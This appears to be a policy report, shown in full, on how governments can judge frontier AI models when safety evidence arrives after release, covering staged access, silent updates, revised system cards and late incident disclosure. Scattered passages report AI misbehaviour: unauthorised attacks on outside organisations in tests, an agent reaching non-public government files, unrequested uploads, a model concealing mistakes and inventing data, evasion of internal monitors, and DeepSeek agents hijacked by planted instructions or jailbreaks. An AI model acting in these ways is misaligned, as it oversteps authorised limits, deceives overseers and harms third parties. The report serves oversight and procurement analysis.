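A ministry that adopted Fable 5 on release day would have lost it on day 3 and regained it on day 22. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an alert from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on their users' nationality. That advice is little help to a ministry outside the United States, whose staff are nearly all foreign nationals under American law. GovAI suggests that American security concerns may now limit European access more than European regulation does.

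### Why developers stage releases

In a staged release, government staff may be able to read about a model before they can use it. Developers have staged several releases since April 2026 because of the models' ability to attack computer systems. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues' *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) makes the case for doing so using a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker.

The developer moves first by deciding who gets the model and when. The defender and the attacker then race over each software flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, while the attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit. In each round a player attempts one step, and a better model raises the chance of success.

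Suppose, with invented numbers, that every step except shipping succeeds half the time, and so takes two rounds on average. The attacker is ready after 2 + 2 = 4 rounds, and the defender ships the patch after 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7. If both had a model so good that no step ever failed, the attacker would need two rounds and the defender four, so the attacker would still be first.

The defender's position is worse than these figures suggest, because users take time to install a patch. If a share ρ of them installs it in each round, an attack k rounds after shipping does damage of

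d × (1 − ρk)

where d is the damage with nobody protected, until everyone has the patch and the damage falls to zero. An attacker can also study the patch to work out the flaw.

Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders gain from having a better model than the attacker, but may be no better off if both sides get the same improvement. In their analysis, early access for defenders therefore works better than either immediate public release or withholding the model from everyone. The reasoning seems sound, but they took their estimates of AI capability from a panel of language models and assumed that the defender can see everything the attacker does.

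The game's main limitation for governments is its single defender. In practice there are many, and the developer, and lately the US government, choose which of them get the model first. A health ministry outside that group gets the model on the same day as the attackers. It can still benefit from other people's early access. Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before any public release of the model, which helps every ministry that installs Firefox updates.

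### Three staged releases

The table compares three staged releases from 2026. An asterisk again marks a commonly reported detail that needs checking.

| Model | Selected users get access | First outside findings published | Public release | Findings compared with public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 Apr | 13 Apr (UK AISI) | None; related model Fable 5 on 9 Jun* | 57 days before Fable 5 |
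| GPT-5.6 Sol | Late June* | 26 Jun (METR) | 9 Jul | 13 days before |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep* | 28 Sep (UK AISI) | Within days of 3 Sep* | Up to 25 days after |

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it would not release the model publicly, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. The company published a system card the same month. UK AISI published its findings on 13 April. MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds* (2026) reports that the model was the first to complete the institute's simulated cyberattack. The model also succeeded in almost three-quarters of attempts at tasks that no model could complete before April 2025.

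Any government could read these results eight weeks before the public got Fable 5. They gave useful warning of what attackers might soon be able to do, but they were much less useful for deciding whether to buy Fable 5, because Anthropic was still building the safeguards that a public version needed. In Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*, the company says models of this capability need stronger cyber protections before wide release. A buyer needed to know how well those protections worked, and the April documents could not include that. Anthropic dated the Fable 5 card 9 June, the commonly reported release date, which gives a publication lag of zero.

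GPT-5.6 Sol is the best case of the three for a government that reads published findings but does not run its own tests. METR published its findings on 26 June, while OpenAI was still limiting the model to vetted partners. If officials in the invented country of Norland had started reading that day and needed 10 days, they would have finished on 6 July, three days before anyone on their staff could use the model.

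The staged release of GPT-6 Astra gave outside readers no such advantage, because the limited stage lasted only days and UK AISI published its first findings about three weeks after it ended. The British government was better placed, since the institute had tested Astra before its public release, according to a Cabinet Office spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

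A staged or planned release can also end without a public model. The Kenyan broadcaster KBC reports that OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to OpenAI's head of safety systems. A ministry that had prepared a purchase based on that model would have had to start again with a different one.

### Which governments had access in the meantime

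At the start of June, the American and British governments were still the only ones known to have had access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic worked with the US government to test the model and put it to use in sensitive departments, according to Mediafax. The British government had access through UK AISI. On 16 April, Anthropic's regional head said that UK financial institutions would get the model within a week (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026)).

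The EU had to negotiate for access to the model. The Decoder reported that in April Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, was learning how the model worked from talks with Anthropic but could not test it. By May, the European Commission had tried for weeks to get access without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. OpenAI, by contrast, was sharing its specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber with the Commission's AI Office, businesses and governments.

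Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May. The two were still settling terms when the American order of 12 June took effect. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that ENISA was cut off, while some early testers, including Dragos and Cisco, kept their access to the preview. In late June, Washington cleared more than 100 American companies and institutions to use Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026).

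ENISA's access was confirmed on 10 September, 156 days after Anthropic had announced the preview (Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026)). By then there was a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which neither ENISA nor UK AISI received. According to ITPro, this was the first time Anthropic had left UK AISI out of its pre-release testing.

The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, who called the decision to skip the tests a "worrying precedent". Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner, said that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth". UK AISI tested Astra that same month, so it still had access to at least one developer's strongest model. But if an agency acting for 27 countries needed five months to get a model, a small country has little chance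 of testing a model between its first limited release and its public release.

### How the pressure reaches a ministry

Employees can put a model into use before anyone in charge has considered it. Millions of people had downloaded the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek within days of its launch, before Italy's data protection authority acted against it in January 2025. On 4 February, the Australian government ordered agencies to remove any copies they found, and South Australia's rules also covered employees' own devices used for work. These instructions show that governments thought the app might be on their systems about two weeks after its launch, though not how many officials were using it.

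Pressure to adopt can come even sooner under an existing contract. Microsoft reportedly added GPT-5 to its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released the model. A department that already paid for Copilot didn't have to buy anything, but that same day it faced the choice of whether to block the new model.

Developers also make very cheap offers directly to governments. The best-known offers came through OneGov, a programme in which the US General Services Administration negotiates software deals for the whole federal government. National agreements followed in 2026, some with much smaller countries.

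| Date | Developer | Public body | Offer or agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Aug 2025* | OpenAI | US federal agencies | ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year* |
| 12 Aug 2025* | Anthropic | All three branches of the US government | Claude for $1* |
| 21 Aug 2025* | Google | US federal agencies | Gemini for $0.47 per agency* |
| 25 Sep 2025* | xAI | US federal agencies | Grok for $0.42 per agency for 18 months* |
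| 21 Jan 2026* | OpenAI | Estonia, Greece, Jordan, Kazakhstan and others | AI tools and training for education* |
| 27 Jan 2026* | Anthropic | UK government | An assistant for the GOV.UK website, starting with jobseekers* |
| 17 Feb 2026* | Anthropic | Rwanda | Three-year memorandum on health, education and the public sector* |
| About 1 Apr 2026* | Anthropic | Australia | Memorandum on AI safety and research* |

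OpenAI offered agencies its service for $1 one day before it released GPT-5. At that price, it is hard for an agency to justify waiting on grounds of cost. An agency that accepted at once was signing up for a service whose main model was about to change, and OpenAI had not yet published the new model's system card. The $1 price covered one year, so by August 2026, agencies that had come to rely on the service had to find the money to keep it or take it away from their staff.

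American agencies had some help evaluating models. According to NIST, CAISI supports evaluation for USAi, a federal service where agencies can try out models, under an agreement with the General Services Administration. Governments elsewhere receive similar offers without a testing body to consult.

Rwanda, which the World Bank classes as a low-income country, signed its memorandum 12 days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. By then Anthropic had published the system card and the longer report on sabotage, but neither UK AISI nor CAISI had published its own report on the model, and Apollo Research had declined to give a formal assessment. Nearly everything the Rwandan government could read about the model when it signed therefore came from Anthropic.

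Agreements like the memorandum usually commit neither side to a particular model, so it would be unfair to treat this one as a decision to deploy Opus 4.6. Rwanda could still choose carefully which systems reach its clinics. The pressure to adopt comes later, once a ministry has trained its staff on one company's product and built services around it, because rejecting that company's next model then becomes expensive.

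A government can also get information from such a deal. In its agreement with Australia, Anthropic reportedly agreed to share findings on its models' capabilities and risks with the country's AI safety institute. The public accounts include no timetable, so it is unclear whether officials will get this evidence any sooner.

### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 as a free chatbot and as weights that anyone could download. Several governments restricted it within weeks, but the only government evaluation in the table came much later.

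| Date in 2025 | Authority | Action | Days after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Jan | Italy's data protection authority | Ordered DeepSeek to limit its processing of Italian users' data | 10 |
| 31 Jan | Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs | Restricted use in government agencies and critical infrastructure | 11 |
| By 1 Feb | Governor of Texas | Banned the app on state devices | 12 or less |
| 4 Feb | Australian government | Barred it from all federal systems and devices | 15 |
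| 5 Feb | South Australian government | Barred it from state systems and devices | 16 |
| By 6 Feb | South Korean authorities, NASA and the US Navy | Blocked it for government use | 17 or less |
| 15 Feb | DeepSeek, while working with South Korean regulators | Withdrew the app from South Korean app stores | 26 |
| 30 Sep | CAISI | Published its evaluation | 253 |

Most of the documents behind these restrictions are about the company and where its users' data goes. In Garante privacy's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the Italian authority says it received a reply from DeepSeek that day and found it entirely unsatisfactory. The company had said it did not operate in Italy and European law did not apply to it. Fortune (2025) dates the Italian block to 28 January, but the authority's notice of the order is from 30 January.

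A rule already barred Taiwan's officials from giving confidential information to generative AI (Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk*). The Ministry of Digital Affairs was concerned that DeepSeek could send data abroad (Digital Policy Alert, *Ministry of Digital Affairs adopted order blocking use of DeepSeek products*). Texas also cited data collection, as well as the danger that the Chinese Communist Party would infiltrate critical infrastructure (OECD, *Texas and Taiwan ban Chinese AI chatbot DeepSeek over security concerns*, 2025).

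Australia could act quickly because it had a procedure ready. The head of its Home Affairs department can direct every federal agency to deal with a security risk, after taking advice from technical authorities. The Australian Government's *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* lists a similar direction on TikTok from April 2023 and one on the Russian security company Kaspersky, issued 17 days after the one on DeepSeek. States then followed the federal decision. The South Australian Government cited DeepSeek's extensive data collection and the risk that a foreign government could demand the data in ways that conflict with Australian law. Western Australian agencies had to report their compliance by 19 February, day 30 (WA Government (2025)).

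None of this required anyone to test R1. A government needs only one good reason to refuse a product, and in this case officials could find it in a privacy policy, a letter from the company or the law of the country where the company keeps the data. Before approving a product, officials have to check for many possible problems, some of which they can find only by testing the model.

CAISI's evaluation found problems of that kind. The centre tested three DeepSeek models, including the original R1, and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords. R1-0528 also complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests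 that used a common jailbreaking method, compared with 8% for the American models.

These results probably would not have changed the decisions of early 2025 about the chatbot, because the governments in the table had already found sufficient reason to refuse it. They mattered much more to anyone who wanted to run the downloaded model on their own computers. Users' data then doesn't have to reach DeepSeek, so the privacy objection largely disappears, but an attacker can still hijack the agent. A ministry considering this in February 2025 needed evidence that CAISI did not publish until September.

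If Norland's health ministry had been deciding on day 40, its margin for the CAISI report would have been 40 − 253 − 10 = −223 days. Other users went ahead in the meantime, and downloads of DeepSeek's models on sharing platforms grew by nearly 1,000% between January and the report.

The restrictions were also limited in scope or duration. Western Australia stated that its position did not extend to other AI products. South Korea's restriction was temporary, and PBS's *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025) describes the withdrawal from app stores as a pause while the company dealt with privacy concerns. Barring one company's app in 15 days shows that a government can move fast on data security, but not that it could judge in the same time whether an American model with an acceptable data contract gives safe medical advice.

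### How long public purchasing takes

A ministry that runs a full tender has much more time than one facing a software upgrade. The European Court of Auditors reportedly found that public procurement procedures in EU countries took 96 days on average in 2021, up from about 63 days ten years earlier. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office put the median time from solicitation to award at 31 days in 2022 for defence contracts and orders above $250,000.

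These figures cover all kinds of purchases, not only AI, and the two bodies may start counting at different steps. Neither figure includes the time a department spends working out what it needs before it invites bids. Times also vary widely around the American median. In an earlier study of 129 contracts related to weapon systems, the same office found times from under a month to more than four years.

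If a tender opens on the day of a model's release, an institute publishes its report on day 20 (about the median found earlier), and officials need 10 days to read it, they are ready on day 30. A European procedure of average length (96 days) leaves them 66 days to spare, and an American one of median length (31 days) leaves 1 day. For DeepSeek R1, even the European tender would have ended in late April 2025, five months before CAISI's evaluation.

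A long tender also has a drawback, because bidders might offer a newer model than the one officials had read about. The model with the highest capability score changes about every seven weeks, so the lead would probably change about twice during an average European tender procedure.

The more common difficulty is that governments can often start using a new model without a tender. Departments with Copilot licences had GPT-5 on the day it was released, and American agencies could get ChatGPT for a dollar under terms the General Services Administration had already negotiated. In those cases, the months of purchasing that would usually have given an institute time to report were over before the model was released.

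## How long does a safety document keep describing the model in use?

A safety document can stop matching the model in use within weeks, even if the developer published it on release day. Developers keep changing models after release, and if a government's contract let it receive a new model without a tender, it will receive those changes without one too. Developers also revise the documents, and some important findings come out only after governments have adopted the model.

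### How a model changes under the same name

A developer can change several parts of a commercial AI model separately, and each change can alter the answers people get while the product name stays the same. Further training changes the weights. The developer can also change the filters that block some requests and answers, the system prompt that gives the model standing instructions users don't normally see, or the routing software that decides which of several models answers a request.

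The same name can also come to refer to a different model. Some developers let customers choose between a fixed snapshot, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and an alias, such as "gpt-5", which points to whichever snapshot the developer currently prefers. When the developer points the alias at a newer snapshot, every customer using it gets a different model without doing anything. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traced DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in 19 months, or about one every two months. A ministry that had studied the first model would probably have been using another by the third month.

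OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models change after launch. It warns that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI first tested.

Changes to filters are harder to spot from a card. OpenAI ran Astra's main tests on harmful requests without the safeguards used in deployment, so customers usually get more protection than the scores indicate. But if OpenAI later loosened a filter, those scores would still be accurate, and an official rereading the card would see no sign of the change.

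### Matching a document to a model

In an August 2026 study, Abraham and Bucknall checked whether outsiders can tell which model a safety document describes and whether customers are still getting it. They covered nine developers that sell access to their own models and seven hosting services, such as AWS Bedrock, that run models for customers. They call an undisclosed change that affects users a "silent update".

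One researcher scored the developers on a 29-question scorecard, using public documents and access available to any software developer. Four other questions applied to the hosting services. The second researcher then checked whether the evidence, more than 270 entries, supported the scores. The table gives the results that matter most to a buyer.

| What the developer provides | Developers, out of nine |
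|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| A documented way to stay on one snapshot | 5 |
| A list showing which snapshot each alias leads to | 2 |
| Release notes that point out safety-relevant changes | 2 |
| A safety document that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way for outsiders to confirm that the model served is the one evaluated | 0 |

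A developer's system usually returns a model name with each answer, but outsiders can't verify the name or check whether the weights, filters and system prompt are the ones the developer tested. The name also often differs from the one in the safety document. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers connect to dated snapshots, and the card doesn't link those names to the snapshots.

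Anthropic comes closest to linking its evaluations to the model in use. It states in the Claude Opus 4.7 card that it ran them on the final released snapshot. However, some of the card's scores for dangerous abilities are the highest that any of several internal versions achieved, including versions without safeguards. This is a sensible way to avoid understating risk, but it means some scores don't describe the released model.

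Staff who use a chatbot through its website have even less information. Seven of the developers offer both a chatbot and an API, and none of them discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses.

A ministry that buys a model through a hosting service could also get something that behaves differently from what the developer's card describes. Microsoft's Azure, for example, applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service for software developers doesn't have. Only one of the seven hosts, Together AI, discloses whether it runs a model at reduced numerical precision, which saves computing power but can change the answers.

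The study measures what companies disclose, so it can't show how often they make silent updates. Nobody repeated the scoring independently, and Meta's service was behind a waiting list for part of the study. Many of the sources date from May 2026 or earlier, before Astra. The results also give the number of developers that document changes in behaviour as both four and three.

These weaknesses matter more for the rankings than for the zero in the last row. Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples to each zero, so an error by the scorer is less likely to have produced it. The finding covers only public evidence, and a developer may keep exact internal records of what it tested and what it serves.

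Abraham and Bucknall argue that the gap is a choice, because another host, Replicate, already identifies each deployed model by a hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if the files do. The argument holds for models whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders couldn't compute the hash of a closed model, so somebody with access, such as UK AISI, would have to confirm it.

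A buyer could instead look for changes by asking the model the same test questions every month. Six of the nine developers have terms of service that might restrict this. Most of the six prohibit only uses that compete with the developer, and a health ministry is unlikely to have such a use. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit benchmarking.

### Documents that change after publication

Google revised its late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 9 May 2025, 23 days after first publishing it, to cover a new version of the model as well as the March version.

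Google also changed which version it called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview". In the April card, the name referred to the March version. The May card used it for the new version and renamed the March version "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". An official's April note that the ministry had "reviewed the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" would then have seemed to refer to the new version, which the official had never read about.

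The figures for the March version changed too. Google reported in April that this version's rate of unsafe text answers was 3.6 percentage points lower than Gemini 1.5 Pro's, and in May that it was 7.0 points lower. Google explains in the May card that it uses new and improved evaluations, so the results aren't directly comparable with those in earlier cards. But in a footnote to the table, Google mentions only the new row order.

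By 9 May, Google had also added the results on severe risks, which the April card lacked. The March version of the model had reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks, which Google sets well below the level it considers dangerous. Google concluded that its models might reach the dangerous level in the foreseeable future and planned to test more often.

Google gave less evidence on the new version. It repeated some of the cyber tests, and the new version solved 22 of 48 challenges, compared with 21 for the March version. For weapons, AI research and deception, Google gave no new results and relied on those for the March version.

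Reusing results is reasonable when two versions are only six weeks apart, and the early alert thresholds exist partly to allow it. But the new version scored higher on one coding test (75.6%, up from 70.4%) and lower on a mathematics test (83.0%, down from 86.7%). Google's assumption that the untested risks had stayed about the same was therefore a judgement.

OpenAI handles revisions more openly. It published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026, the day the rollout began, and lists later changes by date at the top. On 9 September it expanded the discussion of its alignment tests' limitations, adding that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had set up the earlier tests incorrectly. It also added appendices on other products on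 22 and 29 September.

The HealthBench correction shows why a buyer should keep a copy of the version they read, with its date and the name of the snapshot it covers. A health ministry that relied on the 3 September card used wrong figures for the subject it probably cared about most. OpenAI's list of changes includes the correction but not the old scores. Without a saved copy, the ministry couldn't tell whether the correction was large enough to affect its decision, or later show an auditor what it had known at the time.

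### Findings that arrive after adoption

In the overview of the Astra card, OpenAI describes the model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and "staying within its authorized scope". On 28 September, 25 days after Astra's staged release began, UK AISI reported that Astra carried out one type of unauthorised attack in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

Both findings can be true, because a model can misbehave less often in ordinary work and more often in one unusual situation. OpenAI relied on a set of alignment tests and on a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also monitors Astra for misbehaviour whenever the model uses tools for customers, though it found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when instructed to.

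The institute's finding matters most to a government that wants an agent to work unattended, because even a rare attack on an outside organisation could do serious damage. OpenAI's broader results are probably more useful to a clerk who uses Astra to summarise letters and checks every summary.

Suppose the health ministry of Norland, the invented country from earlier, started reading the card on 3 September and approved Astra on 14 September. The corrected health scores would have arrived 8 days after the approval, and UK AISI's finding 14 days after it. If the ministry had decided on 13 October (day 40) instead, it could have considered both.

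Some warning seems to have been available sooner. In early September, Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post on a security company's blog, reported that independent tests had revealed "scope violations and monitoring gaps". An official who followed the security press might have asked OpenAI about this before approving the model, even without the institute's fuller account.

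In August, AISI disclosed another late finding, from an accident in one of its own cyber tests. It had run the test 122 times with several models, and agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. Of the 19 actions AISI counted, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been public since July, took two. Sol was running without its cyber filters, so the result is weaker evidence about the product a ministry would buy.

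### Late news of incidents

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent reportedly gained access to non-public Australian government files. The Australian government learned of this 84 days later, on 10 September. In the meantime, OpenAI had opened GPT-5.6 to the public and begun to release Astra, so any Australian officials considering those models during that period did so without knowing about the incident.

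The 84 days are counted from the incident. If OpenAI took weeks to notice it, part of the delay was a failure of monitoring rather than disclosure, but the officials would have been just as uninformed.

On 16 September, OpenAI announced a voluntary system for disclosing misaligned behaviour by its models. In *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, it also published six reports on behaviour it had observed "in the last six months", though some of the incidents were older. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) dates the earliest to October 2025, so OpenAI may have discovered it only months later. The table compares three of the reported incidents with the Australian one. The April date comes from *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* (The Indian Express), and the table gives ranges for incidents dated only by month.

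| Incident | When it happened | Who learned of it, and when | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model uploaded a file to a public site so that it could cite it | Oct 2025 | The public, 16 Sep 2026 | 320 to 350 |
| A model made another unrequested upload | Jan 2026 | The public, 16 Sep 2026 | 228 to 258 |
| An agent put a workbook online for other agents, despite instructions to use local files | Apr 2026 | The public, 16 Sep 2026 | 139 to 168 |
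| An agent reached non-public Australian government files | 18 Jun 2026 | The Australian government, 10 Sep 2026 | 84 |

Another of the six reports concerned GPT-5.6 Sol, which during training had tried to conceal mistakes and had invented missing historical data. OpenAI published that report 69 days after it made GPT-5.6 publicly available. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI have also disclosed similar incidents months after they happened.

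In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*, OpenAI said one reason for its past delays was that it had often waited to combine several cases in one report or to include them in the system card for a newly released model. Using the new model's card is especially unhelpful to a ministry that has already bought the older model, because its staff have little reason to look there for news about the model they use.

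Under the new system, OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases go on a slower track with no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Fried and Sabin don't report which event starts the count. If the count starts when staff flag a case, the public could still wait months to learn about behaviour that nobody at OpenAI had noticed.

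The deadlines also leave out the cases that governments most need to hear about, because they don't apply to the slower track, which generally covers incidents involving third parties. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the attack on Hugging Face would have gone on that track. The Australian incident probably would have too. Australia learned of that incident after 84 days, which included 60 weekdays, five times the longer deadline. On the slower track, OpenAI still wouldn't have missed any deadline.

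As with security flaws, it is reasonable to take longer over such cases because the affected organisation needs time to secure its systems. OpenAI can publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, and even a few lines would let a ministry postpone a purchase or ask questions. But OpenAI decides whether to publish a notice, and an employee who disagrees with a decision not to disclose can appeal only to senior management.

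Europe has binding deadlines for reporting some incidents, at least for companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice, as OpenAI has. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15. The reports go to the AI Office and national authorities, not the public, so a government outside the EU could still be unaware of an incident weeks after European regulators were told.

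## What can a government do when the evidence is days, weeks or a year behind?

A government that only reads what others publish cannot make the documents appear sooner, but it can choose how long to wait, how much to commit at first and what to demand from the seller. The dates of one recent model show how much time a government gains from each choice.

### One offer, three deadlines

Suppose OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra to the health ministry of Norland, the invented country without testers, on 3 September 2026. The rollout began that day, though the public may have got access a few days later. The ministry must answer within 30, 90 or 180 days, which means by 3 October, 2 December or 2 March 2027. Its officials need 10 days for each document, but they can divide the documents and read them in parallel. The table gives the decision margin in days.

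| Document | Published | 30-day deadline | 90-day deadline | 180-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | 3 Sep (day 0) | 20 | 80 | 170 |
| UK AISI on unauthorised attacks | 28 Sep (day 25) | −5 | 55 | 145 |
| UK AISI on the Zero Energy test | 1 Dec (day 89) | −69 | −9 | 81 |
| *International AI Safety Report*, second edition | 3 Feb (day −212) | 232 | 292 | 382 |

At 30 days, the ministry has read OpenAI's test results, including the health scores that the company corrected on 22 September. It also has a list of risks to ask about from the *International AI Safety Report*, which is based on evidence that ended 277 days before the rollout. UK AISI's finding that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations has been public for five days. An official can read the headline in a minute but needs the 10 days to find out whether the result matters for how a hospital would use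 the model. A report published after the median lag of about 20 days would have left just enough time, with no margin.

A government that waits 30 days can also learn from sources other than the safety documents. In late September, Australia's prime minister told the public about the OpenAI agent that had reached government files, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A ministry that had accepted Astra on release day would have heard this only after becoming a customer.

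At 90 days, officials have had plenty of time to consider UK AISI's first finding, but the second was published only the day before. OpenAI's successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has also been out for about 15 days, so the ministry must choose between the older model, with three months of evidence, and the newer one, with about two weeks of it.

The next three months will probably add less, unless a third *International AI Safety Report* appears, for which no date is public. If it came out on 3 February 2027, with the same 65 days between cut-off and publication as the second report, its margin would be 180 − 153 − 10 = 17 days, and it could include the autumn's findings on Astra. At the recent pace, the lead in capability would change three or four times in 180 days.

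Astra is also a favourable example, because most frontier models get no institute report. For those models, the two middle rows stay empty however long the ministry waits.

### How much lag each decision tolerates

Whether waiting is worthwhile depends largely on how hard the decision is to undo. The ministry can adopt the model now and withdraw it if a later report is bad, or it can wait T days and then decide. Let

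p = the chance that the model has a fault serious enough to withdraw it

q = the chance that a report appears by day T and settles the question

b = the benefit of one day's use of a sound model

h = the harm from one day's use of a faulty model

s = the one-off cost of withdrawing the model

If no report appears, the ministry that waited adopts the model anyway, T days later. On average, waiting is better as long as

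T < qps / ((1 − p)b − ph)

The top of the fraction is the withdrawal cost the ministry can expect to save. The bottom is the model's expected net benefit per day, which the ministry gives up while it waits.

With invented values of p = 0.1, b = 1 and h = 4, the expected net benefit is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 a day. If a report is certain to come, a pilot that costs 5 to close justifies waiting one day, and a national licence that costs 300 to undo justifies waiting 60. But only three of the 20 releases compared earlier have had an institute report, so with q = 0.15 the licence justifies waiting only nine days.

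If a fault in a system does harm of 50 a day, the net benefit is 0.9 − 5 = −4.1, so the ministry shouldn't adopt the model without evidence that a serious fault is much less likely. Nobody has reliable figures for p or h, so the formula is better for ranking decisions than for setting dates.

| Decision | Cost of undoing it | What to read or test first | How late an institute report can be |
|---|---|---|---|
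| Office pilot: 50 staff draft letters and check each one, with no patient data | Low | System card | Months |
| Citizen-facing service: a chatbot answers patients' questions | Moderate, but patients may act on wrong answers first | System card, any findings on safeguards, the ministry's own tests | Until the service opens |
| National licence for all hospitals | High, because of training and dependence on one supplier | The same, plus evidence about the company | Until signature, or later if the contract allows a cheap exit |
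| Critical systems: dose suggestions, or an unattended agent on a hospital network | Some harm may be permanent | Independent results for this version and this use | It can't be late |

A late safety report is less of a problem for a citizen-facing service than it seems, because the ministry has to build the service before anyone can use it. If that takes three months, a report published 40 days after the model's release still comes out well before patients start using the service. The ministry also needs that time for its own tests, since most published evaluations are only in English.

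For critical systems, waiting for an institute's report may achieve nothing. Most of these reports deal with cyber ability, and none measures whether a model suggests safe doses, so a ministry that wants to use a model for dosing would have to commission a clinical test. But UK AISI's September finding on Astra is a good reason to refuse, for now, to let an agent work unattended on a network.

### Waiting, and the case against it

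The simplest rule is a fixed waiting period after a model's release. Fifty days would have been enough for every institute report with a known lag, because the longest lag, counted from the release of the newest model in each report, was 40 days, and reading takes another 10. There is no public example of a ministry applying such a rule to its own purchases.

The closest practice is in the US, where the executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access. US officials can use that time for testing, whereas Norland's officials would be waiting for someone else to publish. Norland can't learn much from the American tests either. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the testing framework it had finalised in August.

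Waiting also has drawbacks, and the case against it is strong. The first drawback is that a government misses out on a model's benefits, which can include better safety. Two British government pilots used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. A ministry that waits 50 days to use a model leaves flaws in its own systems undiscovered, while attackers can use a public model immediately.

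The second drawback is that staff may use the model anyway, on their own phones and accounts. It is unclear how many do. An official who pastes a patient's letter into a private account creates a risk that an approved account would reduce, because it would have a data contract and a log of its use. A ban that staff ignore could therefore be worse than a cautious pilot.

The third argument is that a same-day system card is enough for low-risk work. This seems right for the office pilot. The ministry can finish reading the card by day 10, and it would learn little about drafting letters from a report on how well the model attacks networks.

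The argument fails for the patients' chatbot. OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores on day 19, so a ministry that opened the service based on the release-day card would have relied on wrong figures for most of September. A few weeks is long enough to launch a finished service before the evidence arrives, but short compared with the time needed to build one, so the ministry gives up little by requiring the evidence before launch.

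### Buying the previous generation

A ministry can avoid much of the wait by buying a model that has been public for some time. On 3 September, the obvious choice was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been public for 56 days. METR had published its findings in June, and UK AISI had reported in August on two unauthorised actions by Sol in one of its own tests. By then the ministry could also ask other customers how well the model worked.

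The ministry gets an older and usually less capable model, which isn't necessarily safer. Astra did better than Sol in OpenAI's comparison of misbehaviour but worse in UK AISI's test. Waiting a few weeks also doesn't bring out all the evidence. The UN panel's report on the Hugging Face attack, which involved Sol, appeared on 21 September, 18 days after this imagined purchase.

Some governments end up with the older model without choosing it, as the EU's cybersecurity agency did with Mythos. A government that does choose the older model should ask how long the developer will keep it running, because it may face the same decision again within months if the developer retires that version.

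This option works best for routine tasks that last year's models already handled well. It is a poor choice for finding security flaws, because defenders want a model at least as good as the attackers'.

### Phased approval

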